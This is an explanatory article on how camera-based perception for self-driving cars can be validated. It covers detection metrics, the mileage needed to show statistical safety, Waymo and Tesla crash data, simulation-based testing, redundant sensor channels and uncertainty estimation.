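# Validating camera-based perception for driving without exhaustive testing

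## How a car drives by camera and what validating it means

Some cars now steer, accelerate and brake based on what their cameras record. Neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules, use the camera images to identify what surrounds the car, such as other vehicles, people, lane markings and free road. Engineers call this step perception. A car can only avoid what its perception detects, so before a company puts such a car on public roads, it has to gather evidence that perception fails rarely enough, a process called validation.

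Counting very rare failures would take more road testing than anyone can do, so researchers have looked for other kinds of evidence. Some measure how uncertain a network is about each output, some map which parts of an image influence a decision, and some inspect what the network computes between image and command. Others ask whether a car needs such exact perception at all. Judging these proposals requires some knowledge of how the car processes an image.

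### From image to brakes

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h down a city street, and a delivery van has stopped in its lane 30 metres ahead. Its camera captures one frame, a grid of perhaps a few million coloured pixels.

In the older, modular design, a chain of separate programs processes that frame. First, a detection network draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the van and attaches a class ("van") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The box is measured in pixels, but driving requires distances in metres. A flat image doesn't record depth directly, so the software has to infer distance, for instance from apparent size. If the van is 2 metres tall and the camera's focal length is 1,500 pixels, a box 100 pixels tall puts the van 1,500 × 2 / 100 = 30 metres away. If the box is 10 pixels too short, the estimate rises to about 33 metres. Other systems train a network to estimate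 depth directly, or compare overlapping views from several cameras.

A tracker then links the box to boxes from earlier frames and uses the closing distance to determine that the van is standing still. The van joins a list of objects with positions, speeds and classes, which perception passes to the rest of the system. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls this list the world model. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the remaining stages as prediction, planning and control. Prediction forecasts several seconds of movement for each object, planning picks a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering and brake commands. Many modular cars also use radar, lidar (a laser range sensor) and detailed maps, so they rely somewhat less on their cameras.

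An end-to-end network takes the same frame and outputs a path, or steering and acceleration directly. Engineers don't program the stages in between. They train the whole network at once, commonly by having it imitate human drivers first, and training shapes its internal quantities to suit the whole driving task. Nebot and Berrio Perez trace the idea from early networks that could steer on simple highways to version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), released in 2024, in which a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code.

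If a modular car does not brake for the van, an engineer can check the object list in the log. If the van is missing, perception failed. If it is listed at 30 metres, the fault lies further down the chain. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats being able to pinpoint the faulty module as the main advantage of the modular design. In a pure end-to-end car, the log holds an image, a path and many unlabelled numbers between them. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that even if an analyst found a part of the network that behaved like a van detector, retraining on slightly different data could rearrange it arbitrarily, so the finding might not hold after the next software update.

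The two designs are more alike in practice than this suggests. Some end-to-end methods map an image and a navigation command directly to an action, but *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes others that also learn to output objects, depth or the space that traffic will occupy next. Engineers can again inspect these outputs, but it is harder to determine whether the car's path depends on them.

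### Kinds of perception error

The most feared error is the missed detection, or false negative, in which the van is there but the system does not report it. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) found a case in recorded driving data where a detector failed for about 16 seconds to report a vehicle in the car's own lane. The opposite error is the phantom object, or false positive. One phantom in the same study persisted for 19 seconds, about 20 metres ahead of the car, and the researchers calculated that braking for it would have needlessly slowed the car by about 26 km/h. Neither detector relied on cameras alone, so these errors are not limited to camera-only cars.

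To the driver, a phantom feels like braking for no reason. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), evaluated unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas for four years and closed the case in July 2026, citing low demonstrated hazard. Phantoms are only one possible cause of such braking, but the outcome fits a common intuition that a needless slowdown is usually less harmful than a miss, at least when nobody is following too closely.

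The system can also put an object in the wrong place. A van placed two metres too far away leaves the car two metres less room to brake than the software expects, while one placed too near makes the car brake early. Assigning an object the wrong class is harmful mostly because it leads to wrong predictions, since the software expects a cyclist and a pedestrian to move differently. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, cite the finding that in one fatal crash the software classified a pedestrian first as unknown, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle, while its forecast of the person's path also kept changing.

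Finally, a correct detection can come too late. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) calculates that a car travelling at 30 mph on dry asphalt needs 25.84 metres to stop if the driver takes one second to react. The car covers 13.4 metres of that, about half, before braking starts. A perception system that needs several frames to settle on a detection delays braking in the same way.

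### What a benchmark score measures

Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, collections of images in which people have marked the true boxes by hand. The first job is to decide whether a predicted box D matches a true box G. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|

If a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 80 × 60 = 4,800 pixels and together cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 7,200, so the IoU is 0.67. The threshold for a correct detection is a convention. Volk and colleagues give 0.5 for Pascal VOC, a general image benchmark, and 0.7 for KITTI, a driving one. The predicted box is therefore a correct detection by the Pascal VOC threshold, but by the KITTI threshold it is a false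 detection and the car counts as missed.

Mean average precision (mAP) condenses many such matches into one score. Precision here means the share of reported boxes that are correct, not how exactly a box fits. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes the procedure, which ranks the boxes by confidence and recomputes precision and recall after each one.

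| Confidence | Matches a real car? | Statistical precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, after raising each dip to the highest precision at that recall or any higher recall. In the example, the curve is at 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, at 0.75 from there to a recall of 0.75, and at zero afterwards because the detector never finds the fourth car. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for cars, pedestrians, cyclists and the other classes. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) explains that the COCO benchmark also averages over several IoU thresholds.

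That 0.69 would be the same whichever car the detector had missed. Kaul and colleagues compare a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane with a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Missing either one counts equally against the detector. They calculated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error. On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error. A plain error count therefore mixes a few dangerous errors with many harmless ones.

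IoU has the same weakness for a single box. Seen from above, a box that stops one metre short at the near end of a 4.5-metre car and a box that stops one metre short at the far end both score 0.78, but only the first overstates the gap to the self-driving vehicle. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) identifies this failure to cover the side of an obstacle facing the vehicle. Averaging scores over separate images can also hide failures that appear over time. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) describe objects that flicker in and out of detection across nearly identical video frames, which causes problems for the tracker.

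Still, mAP is useful for ranking algorithms, which Hoss and colleagues observe is its purpose, and it sets no pass mark for safety. The ranking also depends on the metric. Hoss and colleagues report that entries in one detection contest would have finished in a significantly different order if scored by how much perception errors change the planner's behaviour.

A different set of priorities is called "robustness over precision", where precision means exactness. On this view, a car can drive safely on coarse detection, which reports that something is there and roughly where, as long as detection keeps working when the weather, light or scene changes, and engineers should make detection this reliable before they refine outlines and classes.

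### Why ordinary software verification does not fit

For conventional car software, such as the part that controls brake pressure, engineers write down what it must do, divide it into units small enough to review, and test each unit against its specification. Car-safety standards developed around this process. Salay and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Any rule one tries (upright, two legs, walking) excludes some pedestrians, such as a wheelchair user or a child crouching over a ball. So engineers supply examples instead, and the training set serves as the specification, although it can never be complete. Partial rules are still possible. Salay and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would rule out some false detections but would not help find pedestrians the network has missed.

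Testers cannot test every input either. A colour image of one million pixels, with 256 levels in each of three channels, has 256^3,000,000 possible values, a number more than seven million digits long. Almost all of those images are meaningless noise, but separating the street scenes from the noise would require the specification that nobody can write.

Engineers can limit where and when the car drives. The engineering body SAE defines the operational design domain as the conditions (such as roads, speeds, weather and time of day) in which a system is "specifically designed to function". Limiting these conditions narrows the problem but doesn't make it finite. "Dry city streets by day" doesn't specify the colour of people's coats or the angle of the sun, and Abrecht and colleagues conclude that such a description can only be coarse. The description can also go out of date. Electric scooters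 arrived after many datasets were complete, and a detector trained on those datasets would generally label a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

Much of the usual software safety toolkit also assumes readable code. For example, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes cannot be applied to a network's learned weights. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) reports, based on an assessment by Salay and colleagues, that about 40% of established software safety methods do not apply to learned models. The methods that carry over most easily test the software only from outside. This is not enough for a neural network, because two networks with equal test scores can have quite different weaknesses, as Abrecht and colleagues warn.

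### Before release and on the road

Before release, testers can run a network on recorded scenes with known correct answers and count its errors to estimate how often it goes wrong. On the road, there are no correct answers to compare against. A runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while the car drives, must determine whether the network's output for the current scene can be trusted, early enough for the car to slow down or a driver to take over. Mohseni and colleagues note that this is very different from monitoring ordinary software, which involves detecting definite events such as a software crash or a hardware fault. A monitor for a neural network must predict mistakes, and networks can be wrong with high confidence. The monitor will sometimes be wrong too, so it also needs to be validated before release.

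Both layers have failed in Tesla's cars. After Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added software to detect when conditions such as glare were degrading the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the impaired visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine listed crashes.

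FSD in those cars is driver assistance, so the driver stays responsible and is supposed to watch the road. A missed detection then leads to a crash only if the driver also misses the danger or notices it too late. In principle this makes validation easier, but Salay and colleagues caution that drivers may grow complacent and lose skill as the automation takes over more of the work. Evidence about the network alone therefore doesn't establish how safe the driver and network are together.

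In driverless operation, no human in the car is ready to correct the system's errors. Waymo, which runs the largest such service in the United States, combines its cameras with lidar and radar, while Tesla's robotaxis use cameras alone. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* puts Tesla's total at more than 10 million miles and Waymo's at more than 200 million, but adds that Tesla's may include supervised miles. Those miles would be evidence about the car and supervisor together. How much we can learn even from unsupervised miles depends on how rare the failures in question are.

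## Why road miles cannot prove perception safe

Fatal crashes are rare per mile driven. In 2013, the year used in the best-known calculation, about 1.09 people died on US roads per 100 million miles. To show that its car is at least that safe, a company has to drive it so far that a less safe car would almost certainly have killed someone.

### From no deaths to 275 million miles

Treat each mile as a separate trial in which a death occurs with probability p. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is below p, a fleet has to drive so far without a death that a car with rate p would manage it at most 5% of the time:

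(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is tiny. For the US rate, p is 1.09 × 10^-8, so 3/p is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time, and Paddock said that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

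Testing the rate of a more common event, such as injury, takes less driving. Fortune reports 2.29 million road injuries for 2013 and about 3 trillion miles of driving, or 0.76 injuries per million miles. By the same formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. But no large fleet goes that long without an injury, if only because other drivers run into its cars.

Each death raises the required mileage. After one death, the fleet has to drive until a car with rate p would have had at most one death only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−np) × (1 + np) = 0.05 gives np = 4.74, up from 3 with no deaths. The same method gives the other rows below.

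| Deaths during the test | Required value of np | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.51 | 964 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.56 billion |

The company has to set the length of the test beforehand. If it keeps driving until the numbers look good, an unsafe fleet gets many chances to pass by luck.

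The zero-death test shows only that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, and only a far safer car can pass it easily. Showing that a car is modestly better takes much longer. Suppose its true rate is 20% below the human one, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Over 4.97 billion miles, we would expect 43 deaths from this car and 54 from human drivers. The standard deviation for counts of this size is about 6.6, so the gap of 11 is 1.645 standard deviations, just enough for 95% confidence. RAND gives this mileage for a 20% improvement, and the same 100 cars would need about 227 years to drive it. Even then, the company has only about a 50% chance of showing the improvement, because a slightly unlucky death count would hide it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 11 billion miles.

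### Adding what engineers already believe

The 95% in these calculations means that an unsafe fleet would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular fleet is safe. Calculating that probability requires a starting belief about the fleet's safety, which the miles then strengthen or weaken according to Bayes' theorem.

When a test produces few deaths or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting belief, and engineers can seldom justify a complete probability distribution over possible death rates. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask the engineer for only one probability, θ, that the car already meets a design goal, ε. In their example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. They then assume the least favourable distribution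 that fits this probability.

If nobody dies in the test, that distribution has only two points. With probability θ the car's rate is exactly ε, and with probability 1 − θ it is just above the human rate p, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. Each death-free mile makes the safe alternative a little more likely, so after n miles the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are

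θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

An engineer who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, requires multiplying those odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An engineer who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, or 476 million miles. An engineer who is already 95% confident needs no miles. RAND's figure of 275 million miles corresponds to starting at roughly even odds.

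The saving therefore comes from the prior belief, and a single death can eliminate it. After a death, the least favourable distribution instead puts the safe car's death rate at the lowest value the method allows, 10^-15 per mile, which would make even one death extremely unlikely. By the formula of Zhao and colleagues, if a fleet had a death after 69 million miles had been enough to support its safety claim, it would need about 1.5 billion more miles without another death to support the same claim again.

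With 43 deaths, the worst-case Bayesian method requires 78.9 billion miles, about sixteen times the RAND figure. Some of that gap exists because the two methods test different claims. RAND's test only has to show that the fleet's death rate is below the human rate, while the Bayesian method has to show that it is below 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all rates as equally likely needs 6.4 billion miles to support the same claim, so most of the gap comes from the worst-case assumption.

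A belief of 90% has to rest on something other than road miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple backup systems without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify those by conventional means. They think no one has yet solved how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

### Why a mile is not a standard unit of evidence

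Both approaches assume that the car stays the same, but companies change its software all the time. Tesla's *Article 39* is a collection of safety data for its application to bring supervised FSD to Europe. It reports that on city collector roads in North America, cars running FSD had 0.67 major collisions (those in which an airbag or similar restraint fires) per million miles in 2024 and 0.38 in 2025, a statistically significant fall of 43%. Tesla had released a major new version at the end of 2024. If the software caused the improvement, the 2024 miles don't measure how safe the updated car is. An update can also make a car less safe, so strictly the count of miles should start again with each one.

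A company could instead try to extrapolate the trend across software updates. Zhao and colleagues did this with 51 months of Waymo data, in which human test drivers took over from the software 528 times. They fitted eight statistical models, corrected them for past bias, and estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe. If the latest update had sharply increased the failure rate, the forecasts would not reflect it until the next failure, which might kill someone.

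Miles also differ in difficulty. In Tesla's data, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the miles that people drove themselves in Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Highways have far fewer major collisions per mile. If those human drivers had kept their own major collision rate on each type of road but driven FSD's mix of roads, their overall rate would have fallen by 22%. Before adjusting for road type, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile. After adjusting, it had 49% fewer.

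Road testing can also miss most of the rare hazards that engineers often call the long tail. Suppose a network fails on 1,000 kinds of unusual scene, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. Together they cause a failure every 100,000 miles. A test of 10 million miles would produce about 100 failures, but these would reveal only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. Fixing all 95 would reduce the failure rate by less than 10%.

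Even a perfect crash count would not measure perception. Most perception errors are harmless, as Kaul and colleagues found, and a supervising driver or another road user may prevent a crash that the network would have caused. Many crashes are also unrelated to what the car detected. Perception could get worse for months without changing the crash statistics, especially in a car whose lidar or radar compensates for camera errors.

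### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs today's largest driverless fleet, has come close to RAND's number. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to an update it announced that September (Waymo, 2026). The company compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
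|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Crash in which any airbag opened | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

All of these differences are statistically significant. The numbers of airbag crashes in head-on collisions (9 against an expected 13) and secondary crashes (19 against an expected 30) are still too small to show a significant difference. The smallest significant improvement in injury crashes is for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include cases in which someone drove into the back of a Waymo, which reveal little about what the Waymo had detected.

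Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately, and the arithmetic supports this. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had caused none, the evidence that its death rate is lower would fall just short of 95% confidence, and that calculation treats several years of changing software as a single car. Waymo's combined category for serious injuries and deaths is much more informative because human drivers have many more of those crashes than fatal ones. The results in that category support the inference that deaths are lower too, as long as Waymo's few serious crashes are not unusually deadly.

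Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that drivers do not report to the police. Without this correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has few miles. It adjusts for location but not for time of day.

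An independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a smaller but still large figure. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers took the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, removed hundreds of duplicates, and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied widely between cities, with 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

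Road miles can show that a car has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. RAND argued only that nobody could collect this evidence before releasing the cars, and Waymo collected most of it while carrying passengers. Waymo's cars also use lidar and radar, so their record doesn't show that cameras alone would have been enough.

### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla's camera-based FSD has covered far more miles, but with a driver watching. For January to October 2025, Tesla compares major collisions in cars running FSD with those in manually driven Teslas that have active safety features.

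| Road type (North America) | Major collisions with FSD | FSD rate per million miles | Manual rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| City collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

Each of these differences is statistically significant, but their cause is less clear. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may choose to use FSD when driving is easier. If people turn it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the miles they then drive and any crashes count as manual. Tesla does attribute a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the preceding five seconds, which covers last-moment takeovers but not earlier ones. It also limits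 the FSD group to cars with one recent generation of its computer but lists no such limit for the manual group, so the cars in the two groups may differ in age.

Above all, the figures describe a driver and a network working together. A network that missed many vehicles could still have a low collision rate if attentive drivers kept stepping in. Tesla argues that FSD's safety depends on driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over, as well as on how the system drives. That is reasonable for a driver-assistance product, but it means we can't use the table to determine how often the cameras fail.

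Tesla's better-known claims are weaker. Its executives have said that FSD is up to 10 times safer than a human driver. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* summarises a Reuters investigation, which found that the figure compared FSD crashes in which airbags deployed with all US crashes, including minor ones. It also compared relatively new Teslas with an older national fleet. Differences between newer and older cars seem to matter a lot. In Tesla's own data, drivers of Teslas with active safety features had 57% fewer major collisions per mile than drivers of older Teslas without them, and neither group was using FSD.

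Tesla's method uses a closer baseline for the US average, from a government sample of crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. But a car can need towing even if no airbag opened, so this baseline may still include milder crashes than Tesla counts for itself. The government data also don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla splits the national average using the proportions in its own manually driven fleet. It concedes that its assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Koopman reviewed the November 2025 version of Tesla's report and found that none of its headline claims held up after he read the fine print.

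Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports that two US senators asked NHTSA in June to examine Tesla's statistics. Their letter, from Senator Markey's office, cites a Tesla claim of 85% fewer crashes based on a revised method. The senators also asked whether NHTSA had ever requested the underlying crash data.

Tesla's robotaxis appeared to crash about four times as often as human drivers in their first months. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in Austin in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for human drivers. Chance alone would not explain that gap, since 14 crashes are compatible with a true rate between about one per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000. Different definitions might explain it, because Tesla counts a minor collision only if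 the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, while crash reports to NHTSA can include much lighter contact.

### A new version or a new city

Fleet statistics describe past software in the places where it drove. Waymo has had three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271 million miles. If its next release doubled that rate, the company would expect six such crashes over another 271 million miles instead of three, and it could easily mistake the increase for bad luck. Waymo uses a separate set of tests to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough, and later uses the crash data to check whether those tests worked.

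The same problem arises in a new city. In an earlier update, Waymo reported significantly fewer airbag and injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta after 5.4 million miles. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, so even zero serious crashes would have been weak evidence that Waymo was better at avoiding them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles there without a serious crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

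Tesla's European tests show how little a collision-free record can prove. Its engineers drove FSD for 793,000 miles in eight countries with no collisions that Tesla attributes to the system. Over the same distance, manually driven Teslas in North America would have had about 1.6 major or minor collisions on average, and none about one time in five. A clean record in the European tests is even less surprising because roads there are safer and the engineers were ready to intervene. The Dutch regulator has approved the system, but the collision record alone could not have shown that FSD was as safe as ordinary driving in Europe.

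### Making rare events common in simulation

Engineers can reduce the number of road miles they need by creating dangerous situations in a simulator instead of waiting for them to happen. Simulating random drives doesn't help much, because dangerous situations are still rare. If one simulated drive in a million ends in a crash, engineers have to run 50 million drives to see about 50 crashes.

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent in simulation and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one drive in 100,000, and the self-driving car crashes in 10% of those cases. The true crash probability is then one in a million. Engineers set the simulator so that a sharp cut-in happens on every second drive, 50,000 times as often as in reality. In 1,000 drives they see about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. They count each crash as only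 1/50,000 of a crash, so the estimate is 50 / 50,000 / 1,000, or one in a million. Without importance sampling, they would need about 50 million drives to see the same number of crashes.

A simulated drive x receives the weight f(x)/g(x), where f is its probability in real traffic and g its probability in the altered simulator. Each drive that ends in a crash counts as its weight, every other drive counts as zero, and the average over all drives is an unbiased estimate of the real crash probability. This only works if f is right. If sharp cut-ins are three times as common as the engineers believe, the true risk from them is three times the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any hazard that nobody put into the simulator.

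Choosing which situations to make more frequent is hard when a crash depends on many small movements by several cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. Reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through trial and reward, usually works poorly here because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on physical tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and estimated its crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than they could have through ordinary driving.

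If that speed-up applied in full, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000. The reduction is much less certain for perception, because the surrounding cars existed only in software and the test car's cameras had no physical vehicles to detect. The experiment is good evidence about how a car responds to dangerous traffic once it has the positions of the other road users. Testing the cameras too would require simulated images, and it is an open question whether a network relies on the same evidence in simulated images as in real ones.

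Adaptive stress testing is used to find plausible failures for engineers to fix, not to estimate a failure rate. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) used a learning algorithm to vary the surroundings of a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They rewarded the algorithm for finding collisions, with larger rewards for collisions that were likely to happen in practice. If such a search finds no failures, it may have missed them.

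### Testing two channels separately

The other way to reduce the miles needed is to build two perception systems that can each detect obstacles alone, and test them separately. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, has built a car around this idea, with cameras as one channel and radar and lidar as the other. If each channel has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours (10^-4 per hour) and the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour with a probability of 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-8, or once in 100 million hours. Showing this directly would take 3/10^-8, or 300 million, hours without a joint failure. Showing that each channel fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes only 30,000 failure-free hours, and the same drives can test both.

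The saving depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. If 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, joint failures from shared causes occur at 0.01 × 10^-4 = 10^-6 per hour. Coincidental failures add about 10^-8. The system therefore fails about 100 times as often as simple multiplication suggests, and testing each channel separately would not reveal the difference. Plausible shared causes include dense fog and a child hidden behind a parked van.

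In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua allow for some dependence between failures. They require only that the probability of a joint failure be at most c times the product of the separate probabilities, for some constant c. In the example with 1% shared failures, c is about 100. Their argument works well if c is small, so a company using it needs evidence of how large c is.

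Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic tested whether neural networks fail independently in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021). They trained several networks on the same image-recognition task and found that the networks failed on the same examples, even when the researchers kept the training data, network designs and training runs separate, or trained the networks specifically to make different mistakes. Some examples seem to be hard for any network. To imitate different sensors, the researchers then gave the networks different two-dimensional views of three-dimensional handwritten digits. This reduced the correlation between failures more effectively, but not enough to achieve the saving in test data that independent systems would allow.

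Digits are much simpler than streets, and two views of the same digit are more alike than a camera image and a radar signal, so we cannot infer from the experiment how strongly Mobileye's channels are correlated. The experiment is more relevant to a camera-only car, where a second network would use the same images, or images from cameras exposed to the same glare and rain. Multiplying the two networks' failure rates is unlikely to be justified there.

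A second channel also introduces a tradeoff between missed objects and false detections. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses fewer objects but brakes for false detections from both. If it brakes only when both channels report an obstacle, it avoids most false braking, but a miss by either channel is then enough to cause a failure.

A company could try to measure how many failures the channels share. To keep the joint rate near 10^-8, no more than about one failure in 10,000 may have a shared cause. By the 3/p rule, showing this takes 30,000 failures of one channel, with the other working during all of them. At one failure per 10,000 hours, collecting that many in ordinary driving would take 300 million hours, the same time needed to test the whole system directly.

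## Estimating how uncertain a detection is

Road testing measures a network's average failure rate, but a runtime monitor has to assess whether the current detection is reliable. One signal it can use is the network's predictive uncertainty, a number or range that describes how far an output may be wrong. For example, the output might be "a van 30 metres away, give or take 2 metres".

In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2018) argue that engineers should treat perception as a kind of measurement. In other fields, people who measure things rarely know the true value, so they estimate each measurement's uncertainty and list its sources. A safety requirement could then limit how uncertain perception may be in each driving situation. Czarnecki and Salay list seven sources for perception: vague definitions of what counts as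 a pedestrian, gaps in the training and test scenes, difficult views, sensor limits, labelling mistakes, the trained model itself, and differences between development and the road.

A network can estimate only some of these. If the people who labelled the training images consistently skipped half-hidden pedestrians, the network would learn to skip them too, and no estimate based on the same labels would reveal the problem.

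### Noise and lack of knowledge

An output can be uncertain because the image doesn't contain enough information. A van in thick fog looks like a grey smudge, and even an excellent network could not determine whether it is 30 or 35 metres away. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training images don't reduce it. An output can also be uncertain because the network has not learned to interpret the image, as when a detector trained before electric scooters became common gets a sharp picture of a scooter rider. This is epistemic uncertainty, and training on more images of scooter riders would reduce it.

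To separate the two, engineers can use several versions of a network. Suppose each of M versions outputs a distance μ_m and a variance σ_m² that describes how noisy it estimates the measurement to be. If μ̄ is the mean of the M distances, then

total variance = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)²

The mean of the predicted variances estimates the noise, and the variance of the predicted means estimates the lack of knowledge. In fog, three versions might all put the van at 30 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres, for a total variance of 9 + 0 = 9. On a clear day, they might put an unfamiliar vehicle at 26, 30 and 34 metres, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, for a total variance of 1 + 10.7 = 11.7. The total standard deviations are similar, at 3.0 and 3.4 metres, but only the second case needs more training data.

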